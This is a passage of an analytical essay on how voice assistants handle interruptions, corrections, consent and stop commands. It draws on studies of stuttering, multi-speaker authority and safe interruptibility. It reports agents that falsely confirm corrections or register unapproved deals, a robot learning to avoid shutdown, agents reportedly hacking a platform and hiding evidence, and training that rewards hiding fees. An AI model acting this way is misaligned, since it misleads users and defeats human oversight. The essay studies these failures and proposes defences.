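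A false "got it" is likely to affect users differently from a cut-off, because it removes their reason to try again. Cao and colleagues' robot twice lost its place after an interruption. In one case, a participant said "okay" over the word "parachute", and the robot continued with "It can be used as a shelter". The participant asked what "it" was, and the robot explained. Listeners can notice a missing word, but they have no such cue when an assistant says "40 euros, got it" and the bank still has the amount as 50.

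Popoca Moran and colleagues came closest to measuring this kind of error, though they used a program instead of human users. In 15 calls per system, the program said things like "ok" and "mm-hm" while the agent was talking, and the researchers checked which deals the agent then registered.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals registered | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Registered without the caller's acceptance | 5 | 7 | 1 |
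| Registered just after an "ok" spoken over the agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In one call, the haulier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The Pipecat agent began to offer sixteen thousand and something, the recording played "Ok", and the agent registered a deal at 16,500. The caller had heard only the beginning of the agent's planned message, but the log contained all of it, including a final question asking whether they agreed. The language model therefore processed the "Ok" as an answer to that question. The same problem occurred with the unheard fee, but here the agent acted on it.

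These counts show that an agent can record something the caller never agreed to, but they don't measure how that affects the caller. To measure this, researchers could have an assistant apply some corrections and acknowledge others without applying them, let users discover the errors at different points, and then ask whether they would let the assistant make another payment.

### What people's preference for GPT-Live shows

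OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version with Advanced Voice Mode, their turn-based predecessor, in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. People judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and said which model they preferred overall. They strongly preferred both new models to the old one. This result is plausible because OpenAI says the older system relied on silence and could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

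But people can enjoy a conversation without knowing whether the assistant did what they asked. An assistant that warmly acknowledged a correction but never applied it could do well on all these measures, because a rater would have to look at the payment to find the mistake. People may also miss differences they can hear. Skantze and Irfan's participants didn't rate the silence-based robot as significantly slower, although its median reply took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 for the other robot.

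OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live-1 did better than Advanced Voice Mode on simulated telecoms support calls. This result is more relevant to whether the assistant completes tasks, but an overall score doesn't show how it handled corrections. GPT-Live did poorly on withdrawn requests in Joi-Bench-Task, which is a reason for caution.

### People who stutter

Most of the people in these experiments spoke fluently enough for a detector to work. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a study from Apple, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked 61 people who stutter about voice assistants. Twenty-five said that assistants cut them off often or always, and of the 59 who answered a question about what kept them from using assistants more, 36 cited being cut off. One cut-off can also make the next more likely, because pressure to hurry can worsen a stutter. One participant said of a smart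 speaker that treats any hesitation as the end of speech, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

The researchers also collected recordings from 91 people who stutter. Apple's end-of-speech detector was set to cut off about 3 per cent of requests from the general population. In a group of 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8 per cent of requests, and for seven of them it cut off more than half. Cut-offs were most common among people with frequent blocks, which are involuntary and often silent stops in speech.

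Lea and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the detector. They used the other 50 speakers to choose three new settings, each of which required the detector to be more certain before it stopped listening.

| Setting chosen for | Requests cut off | Median time before it stops listening |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
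| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

The assistant still has to prepare its answer after that. If this took another 1.5 seconds, as it did in Maslych and colleagues' system, users on the "moderate" setting would wait about 3.7 seconds. Many people who stutter might accept that wait to be able to finish their sentences, but it would be a poor default, so it makes sense to let each user choose.

A button that the user holds down while speaking avoids the trade-off. All 27 participants who had used one found it useful, and some said it made them feel less rushed. The button would also keep "no, 40" in the same request as "Transfer 50 euros to Robert", however long the speech block between them.

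Lea and colleagues also adjusted the speech recogniser and deleted unlikely repetitions from its output. Together these changes reduced the average word error rate from 25.4 to 9.9 per cent. Deleting repetitions needs care in a banking assistant, because "four, four" may be a stutter or two digits of an account number.

Detectors have improved since then. *TurnBench* (2026) found that detectors using sound alone still respond too readily, while those that also use the words make fewer false alarms. OpenAI says ChatGPT Voice now waits when the user pauses to think. Word-based prediction should help someone who blocks mid-sentence, but less if the block comes where the request already sounds complete.

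Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Lea and colleagues' cut-off test on GPT-Live or a similar model, so it isn't clear how much the improvement helps people who stutter.

### Aphasia, dysarthria, age and second languages

The evidence is thinner for other groups. Lea and colleagues cite earlier work on the difficulties speech recognition causes people with aphasia, a language impairment that can make words hard to find, and dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. They think their changes might help people with other speech disabilities, but they tested only people who stutter. Longer waiting times should help someone with aphasia who is searching for a word, but wouldn't do much for someone with dysarthria whose "stop" is too quiet for the detector or too unclear for the recogniser.

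Among older people, the best-documented problem is again the pause. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes work by Addlesee and Eshghi on assistants for people with dementia, which often started talking when users paused briefly mid-sentence, leaving them frustrated. Waiting longer doesn't prevent every error. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) tested an agent that interviewed 30 participants, made up of patients and people who knew them. Participants described the agent as patient and said it didn't interrupt, but it ended seven interviews because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop.

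A voice assistant may interrupt second-language speakers when they pause to find a word, and its recogniser may mishear the word. Accented voices lowered some success rates in τ-Voice, but those voices were synthetic, so measuring the effect of hesitation would require recordings of real second-language speakers.

### Other languages

Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, built two French versions of Full-Duplex-Bench from real conversations. One uses telephone calls between Canadian French speakers, mostly friends and family. The other uses European French hotel bookings, in which a human operator answered callers who thought they were talking to a machine. The table compares PersonaPlex, which works in English, with the people in the original recordings.

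| | PersonaPlex, English test | PersonaPlex, Canadian French | PersonaPlex, European French | People, Canadian French | People, European French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a pause | 30.0% | 44.7% | 22.7% | 19.3% | 4.0% |
| Takes over after a finished turn | 94.1% | 78.7% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 99.0% |
| Responds to an interruption | 95.5% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 92.1% |
| Rating of that response, out of 5 | 4.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.93 | 2.83 |

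PersonaPlex still responded to most French interruptions, but its answers were almost worthless. A company that checked only the timing could therefore release an assistant that stops talking when interrupted but doesn't understand what the user says. The ratings are also questionable, because a language model gave real people less than 3 out of 5. People took 1.6 to 2.2 seconds on average to respond to an interruption, while PersonaPlex took 0.3 to 0.6, so the fastest response isn't necessarily the most natural.

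PersonaPlex took over during pauses about twice as often in the Canadian calls as in the European bookings, so Soltani and Boulianne's conclusion that most timing measures behave similarly across languages seems too broad for pauses. The human speakers differed even more between the two sets, which suggests that chatting with a friend and booking a hotel have different rhythms in any language. The English recordings also come from different settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

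Little of this research examines cultural differences in overlapping speech. Usual reply times differ between languages, so the same delay could seem slow to one user and hurried to another. Negi and colleagues describe a test in ten Indian languages, and its developers warn that the events they extracted differ between languages. Such tests count pauses and overlaps but don't measure whether the speakers minded them.

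Corrections can also fail because the speech recogniser drops part of them. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' Spanish calls, the caller says "dieciocho mil... no, dieciocho mil quinientos", changing 18,000 pesos to 18,500. The recogniser in the two cascaded systems usually dropped the last word, "quinientos" (five hundred). Of the 12 replies that revealed which amount these agents had understood, 11 used the old one. All seven of GPT-Live's replies that revealed an amount used the new one. To the caller, the cascaded agents would seem to have ignored a correction that never reached them. All the recordings came from one speaker, so the study can't show how often other callers' corrections would be lost.

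## When an assistant should give way, and what oversight by voice needs

How an assistant should respond to an interruption depends on which mistakes matter most, so a better detector can't settle the question. Stopping for every sound is tiresome, but ignoring a genuine "stop" can cost the user money. Once an assistant can book, pay and send messages, interrupting it is also the main way to supervise it by voice.

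### Three policies

The simplest policy is to yield to any user speech at once. The user can always interrupt, without having to find the right words or keep talking over the assistant. Because the assistant doesn't need to interpret the speech first, it can fall silent in about a quarter of a second, as GPT-4o Realtime did in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*. A mumbled "stop" works as well as a clear one, and developers know in advance what the assistant will do.

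An assistant that judges the meaning first behaves more like a person. In the English telephone calls described earlier, most overlaps involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement, and stopping for those would have been a mistake. Judging can also be quick, since Xia and colleagues' detector reacted 0.39 seconds after a real interruption began. The sample instructions in *Voice prompting*, OpenAI's guide for developers, leave the model to judge whether the user is only correcting something, and whether the latest sound is hold music, a television or a side conversation.

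A more cautious policy is for the assistant to stop talking and pause its actions on weak evidence, but to resume or take an irreversible step only on strong evidence. A needless pause delays the conversation by about a second, while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, so it makes little sense to require the same confidence for both. The pause also gives the assistant time to hear the rest of what the user is saying.

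Some invented costs show how far apart the two standards can be. Let a needless pause cost 1, a needless extra question 2 and a wrong payment 50. If $q$ is the probability that a sound is an objection, the assistant should pause when

$$50q > 1-q$$

If $p$ is the probability that the user has agreed to the payment, the assistant should pay without asking again only when

$$2p > 50(1-p)$$

It should therefore pause once $q$ exceeds about 0.02, but pay only if $p$ exceeds about 0.96.

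With a threshold of 0.02, noise in a kitchen would interrupt the read-back of every payment. The assistant can avoid much of this by deciding separately when to stop talking and when to pause the payment. Users won't notice a half-second delay in a payment, so the assistant can pause it after almost any sound and keep talking until it has slightly better evidence that the user is interrupting.

### A cough, "wait", an early "yes" and a bystander

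Suppose the assistant is saying, "The room is free on Friday, it costs 140 euros, and there's no refund. Shall I book it?"

| The assistant hears | Yield at once | Judge first | Pause first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cough | Stops for nothing | Keeps talking | Stops briefly, then resumes |
| "Wait" | Stops talking, but any work may continue | Stops if it interprets the word correctly | Stops talking and holds the booking |
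| "Yes", before the price | Stops before the price and may book | May take the word as consent | Reads out the price and asks again |
| A bystander's "cancel it" | Stops and may cancel | Depends on recognising who spoke | Holds the booking and asks the user |

Coughs are a reason for an assistant to judge whether a sound is an interruption before it stops speaking, but the harm from a false stop depends on what the assistant does next. Callers to the Pittsburgh bus line hung up less often when the system resumed its prompt. If the software keeps the unplayed audio, the assistant can pick up where it left off, so pausing for a cough is a small nuisance.

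"Wait" is as ambiguous as a bare "stop", and the user could also be talking to someone at the door. An assistant that interprets the word before reacting has to choose a meaning after a single syllable. Pausing both the speech and the booking for a second or two works for any of these meanings, whereas yielding at once stops only the speech and lets the booking continue.

The early "yes" causes trouble for the first two policies. If the assistant yields at once, it cuts off the price, and the last thing the user said is "yes". Judging the meaning may not help, because the word does express agreement, and the assistant also needs to know what the user had heard by then. The bystander's words are clear too, but the assistant can't be sure who spoke them. Cancelling can be irreversible if the hotel then sells its last room to someone else, so an assistant that pauses first shouldn't cancel on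 weak evidence either.

Judging a sound before pausing seems best for an assistant that only talks. If the assistant also acts, pausing first handles the three spoken cases better, although a cough then causes a short break. But a pause isn't always safe. A fare can expire while the assistant holds it, a robot arm shouldn't freeze with a hot pan over someone's lap, and a driver needs to hear "turn left" before the junction. Developers therefore have to decide what a safe pause is for each action.

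### Warnings and required disclosures

Some developers turn off barge-in when the user needs to hear the whole message. *Interruption Handling*, a guide from the voice-agent company Smallest.ai, recommends allowing interruptions by default but blocking them during payment confirmations, legal disclaimers, safety information and one-time codes. It also suggests blocking them during replies shorter than two seconds, which would end almost as soon as the assistant could stop.

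Payment confirmations are a poor choice for uninterruptible playback if the money hasn't left yet, because the read-back is when a user is most likely to notice that 50 should be 40. Even after the payment, the user may need to object while the bank can still cancel it. Playing a message in full also doesn't mean that the user took it in. Someone saying "No, no, 40" over a disclaimer probably isn't listening to it, although the log will record every word as played.

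A better rule is to make the action depend on the disclosure. The user can interrupt the sentence about a fee at any point, but the assistant doesn't charge the fee until the user has heard the disclosure.

A customer may also say, "I know, skip it." Whether the assistant can agree depends on the law and on the bank's instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, generally ranks developers above users, so a bank's instruction to read out a disclosure would normally prevail over the customer's wish to skip it.

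The strongest reason for an assistant to talk over the user is to give an urgent warning. If someone is about to mix bleach with an acid cleaner, a warning given after they finish speaking may come too late, and the assistant can't prevent the harm by withholding an action of its own. Under the Model Spec, a voice assistant should be interruptible by default, but it may politely ask to finish an important point, such as a safety instruction. This exception has to stay narrow, because an assistant that considered all its advice important would keep talking over users.

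### Consent to words the user hasn't heard

A "yes" should count only for the terms the user had heard before saying it. For each term, the software can compare two times:

$$t_{\text{yes}} \geq t_{\text{end}} + r$$

Here $t_{\text{yes}}$ is when the user began to say "yes", $t_{\text{end}}$ is when the user's device finished playing the term, and $r$ is the shortest time a person could take to react, about 0.2 seconds.

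Suppose the device finishes playing "Friday" at 1.4 seconds, "140 euros" at 2.9 and "no refund" at 4.3, and the user says "yes" at 3.0. The "yes" covers the date but almost certainly not the price, because a user who answers a tenth of a second after the price must have started to respond before hearing all of it. The assistant should ask again: "It's 140 euros, with no refund. Shall I book it?" A regular guest who knew the price would find this unnecessary, but it takes only a few seconds.

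The comparison needs an accurate record of playback. Pydantic, a developer software company, describes a voice tool that can't cut the xAI model's transcript after a barge-in, so it records the stopping point only in its own history. The model's transcript may still include the price the user didn't hear. Developers should use ordinary code to check consent against the application's history before the booking goes through.

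Popoca Moran and colleagues' calls show that the risk is real, since one agent registered a deal after an "Ok" spoken over the start of its offer. A later "fine" wouldn't have justified registering the deal. The same principle applies in the scoring of μ-Bench, Lin and colleagues' test of group conversations, where nothing a person says later can justify an earlier action.

A user can consent to a price before hearing it. Someone who says "Book it if it's under 150 euros" has already agreed to 140, and the assistant can act on that as soon as it knows the price. A user who only says "yes" halfway through the assistant's sentence hasn't set any such limit.

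### Authority when several people speak

In one of μ-Bench's examples, a family is driving to the airport and a parent needs to arrive before 10:00. A child interrupts to ask for a detour to a park. The assistant shouldn't ignore the request, but the child can't authorize the change alone, so the assistant has to check whether the new route meets the deadline and then get the parent's approval.

Lin and colleagues' main score is strict:

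$$\text{success} = S \wedge \left(\bigwedge_{u} V_u\right) \wedge P$$

$S$ is true if the tools and the final records are correct. $V_u$ is true if the assistant dealt properly with person $u$, which may mean refusing a request. $P$ is true if it kept everyone's private information private. A session passes only if $S$, $P$ and every $V_u$ are true, so it fails if the assistant pleases the child at the parent's expense. A stricter version of the score also fails any session in which the assistant made an unauthorised tool call or attributed a tool call to the wrong person, even if the final outcome was correct.

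In the cases without tools, the best of 13 assistants succeeded 62 per cent of the time, and none of the open models reached 20 per cent. The open models rarely broke permission or privacy rules but were poor at tracking who had asked for what. Their low rate of violations offers limited reassurance, because an assistant that does very little has few chances to break a rule.

Knowing who is speaking helps an assistant, but doesn't prevent most failures. Lin and colleagues gave the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 the overlapping speech one turn at a time, with speaker labels and cues to the meaning. Its success rate rose from 19 to 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the sessions still failed after the researchers had removed most of the difficulty of hearing several people at once.

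Real assistants don't receive such labels. Lee, Song and colleagues, in *Still Between Us?*, argue that current speech models can't distinguish a third person's interruption from the user's own continuing speech. They built a training set of 88,000 examples, including difficult ones meant to make models prioritize the sound of the voice. This addresses a weakness of judging by meaning alone, since "cancel it" means the same thing whoever says it.

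Speaker recognition compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts it if the two are similar enough. A stricter threshold keeps out more of the other people but rejects the owner more often. If a system wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the owner's commands and accepts 2 per cent of other people's, then over 900 commands from the owner and 100 from others, it would refuse the owner 45 times and obey someone else twice. Both rates are likely to be worse for a single shouted "stop", which contains little speech to compare and may sound unlike the calm stored sample. The system could also accept a recording or clone of the owner's voice.

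An assistant can rely less on recognizing who is speaking if pausing requires less authority than proceeding. For example, anyone in the room could pause a payment, but only the account holder could resume or cancel it. A child could still disrupt the assistant by repeatedly saying "stop", but couldn't spend or lose anyone's money.

For serious actions, the account holder can confirm on a phone that is already signed in, which is better evidence of identity than a voice. Two people at the same microphone would both normally reach the model as the user, so the Model Spec's ranking of developers and users doesn't determine which speaker has priority.

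### What an honest "got it" requires

An assistant shouldn't confirm a correction until the task state has changed. If an action has already begun, it should also tell the user what has happened and what can't be undone, so the user can decide, for example, whether to call the bank.

Xu and colleagues use "agency closure" to mean everything an assistant does after it receives authority to act. It carries out the action, observes the result, checks it against the intended result, repairs any mismatch and tells the user the outcome. They stress that choosing a tool isn't the same as running it, and that running it doesn't prove anything changed. An honest reply to "No, 40" therefore depends on how far the transfer has got.

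| State of the transfer | Honest reply |
|---|---|
| The assistant heard the correction but hasn't stored it | "One moment." |
| The new amount is stored and nothing has gone out | "I've changed it to 40 euros. Nothing has been sent yet." |
| The bank has received a cancellation but hasn't answered | "I've asked the bank to cancel the 50 euros. I don't know yet whether it worked." |
| The bank has confirmed the cancellation | "The bank has cancelled the 50 euros. Shall I send 40?" |
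| The bank has made the payment and can't recall it | "Robert has already received 50 euros, and the bank can't take it back." |

Users expect an answer in about a second, and a bank may take longer, so the first reply matters. The assistant can say "One moment" to fill the silence without promising anything, whereas "40, got it" could be false by the time the user hears it. *Voice prompting* recommends that the model skip its introduction when the user is only confirming, correcting or declining something. Making the change before reporting it gives the assistant one less chance to announce a change that hasn't happened.

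The developer can make the stronger replies depend on the task record, so that the assistant can't confirm a cancellation before the bank has replied. A language model could still choose the wording. This is less natural than letting the model reply freely, and it adds delay, but accuracy matters more when a user asks where their money is.

### Should "stop" depend on the model's judgement?

The advantage of leaving "stop" to a full-duplex model such as GPT-Live-1 is that the model can recognize more phrasings than any list could cover. It can interpret "hang on a sec" or "actually, leave it" in several languages, and it can recognize that "Tell Robert to stop calling me" isn't an order to be quiet.

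The weakness is that the same model does the task and decides whether the user wants it to stop. If it has misinterpreted the task, it may misinterpret the objection too. Because its output is sampled, it may respond differently to the same objection on another run. It may also react late because it is speaking, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. If it has crashed, it can't respond at all.

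A separate path avoids some of those failures but adds others:

| Separate path | Strengths | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A button | Works in noise and for people with unclear speech, and on a signed-in phone it helps show who pressed it | Hard to reach while driving or cooking, and no use across the room |
| A fixed phrase | Leaves the hands free and needs only a small recogniser | Users must remember it, and a television can say it |
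| An outside detector | Needs no special words and can react very fast | Stops for coughs, or needs a model of its own to judge meaning |

A detector that uses a second language model to judge meaning is only partly independent of the first, because noise or an unusual accent could mislead both. Suppose each detector misses 10 per cent of genuine stops, and either can pause the assistant. Both would miss only 1 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they always failed on the same voices. Using two detectors also increases false pauses. If each reacts wrongly to 5 per cent of sounds and their errors are unrelated, together they would react wrongly to nearly 10 per cent.

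A stop control must halt the assistant's actions as well as its speech. Microsoft's *Voice Live API reference* lists one command that cancels a reply in progress and another that approves or rejects a tool call awaiting approval. A stop button that sent only the first command would silence the assistant without stopping a payment. Rejecting the tool call would block the payment only if it hadn't already started, so the button also needs a way to request cancellation from the bank.

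OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of outside stop, in which software checks both the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If the software detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. For biological and chemical dangers, automated monitors may end the call and can degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it.

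The monitors show that a full-duplex model doesn't have to control its own off switch. But they protect against dangerous content and wouldn't necessarily react if the assistant sent 50 euros after the user had said 40. The card gives no figures for how quickly they act or how often they end a harmless call. Delegated work can also continue after a call ends.

It seems most sensible to give the user a separate way to pause everything, and to use the model to work out what the user wants next. The pause shouldn't depend on the model's output. Resuming an ordinary conversation can, but resuming a payment should also require the account holder's confirmation.

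### What companies have said about stopping

The Model Spec has a rule on voice interruptions, and it also prohibits models from pursuing goals of their own, including avoiding shutdown. Under the Spec, a model acting for a user should also carefully control its real-world side effects, even when the instructions leave details open. That would be a reason not to send money in response to an unclear "mm-hm".

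Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code requires the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. Any violation counts as a failure. An assistant that ignored "stop" and completed a bank transfer perfectly would therefore fail, although it might pass a test that checked only the bank's records.

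Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct will guide AI models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would use the code in training after six weeks of public consultation. The code is therefore a statement of intent, and there is no evidence yet of what training a voice assistant on it achieves.

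Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, puts less weight on training. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He says the controls on what it can access and do must sit outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task. He traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

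Training makes it more likely that the assistant will respond properly to "wait", and outside controls limit the damage when it doesn't. Nadella also warns against using one opaque model to watch another inside an opaque system, which is a reason to keep at least one stop path simple enough to test completely. He wants tamper-proof, human-readable records that don't rely on the model's own account. For a voice assistant, that would mean keeping the bank's reply and the playback times, since a transcript of the assistant saying "cancelled" is weak evidence that anything was cancelled.

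None of these documents sets a maximum time for stopping or explains how to identify an authorised person by voice. Stopping "mid-task" is also a demanding standard when the task takes less time than saying "stop". With an instant payment, a person can usefully intervene only before the assistant sends it.

### Agents that learn to avoid interruption

A model might also learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward during training. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it back in. Fetching now earns less than the designers intended, so the robot may learn to stay inside. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch.

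They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action in slightly different ways:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $Q$ is the estimated value of an action in a given situation, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, while Sarsa uses $a'$, the action the agent actually takes there, which a person may have forced on it.

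Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting inside, and a person forces it back empty-handed on half of its trips. With Sarsa and no discount for later rewards, the robot learns that going outside is worth about 0.5, so it stays in. With Q-learning, the value stays at about 1, because the update uses the best next step from outside, which is to fetch the box. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too. The agent must still get enough uninterrupted experience to learn the task, so a person can't stop it every time from the start.

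The proof helps to separate an interruption from a punishment, but it doesn't guarantee that a voice assistant will accept "stop", because it covers idealised learners that can try each action repeatedly. A large language model can also predict from its general knowledge that a stop will prevent it from finishing a task, even if it has never been stopped.

Nobody seems to have reported a voice assistant that learned to avoid interruption in this way. The failures described earlier have simpler explanations, such as a detector with a high threshold or a model that switches slowly from speaking to listening. Reuters reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to hide the evidence. This is a serious case of agents evading oversight, but they weren't voice assistants, and the case doesn't show that interruptions during training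 caused the behaviour.

Voice assistants could still develop a milder form of the problem without planning to resist. Suppose training rewards only completed payments, and 10 in 100 users cancel when they hear the fee. For every 100 users, an assistant that states the fee before paying completes 90 payments, while one that states it afterwards completes 100, so training would favour the second. It might also favour speaking without pauses, or putting the price at the end of a long sentence, if either led to fewer objections.

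Developers could check for this by playing the same "stop" at the same point in two conversations that differ only in how much reward the assistant would lose by stopping. If it ignored the word more often when the loss was larger, poor speech recognition would be an unlikely explanation. They could also check whether successive versions of a model leave shorter pauses, mention the price later and make payments earlier. To prevent the problem, they can reward a correct cancellation as highly as a completed payment, and give no credit for a payment that the user had no chance to stop.
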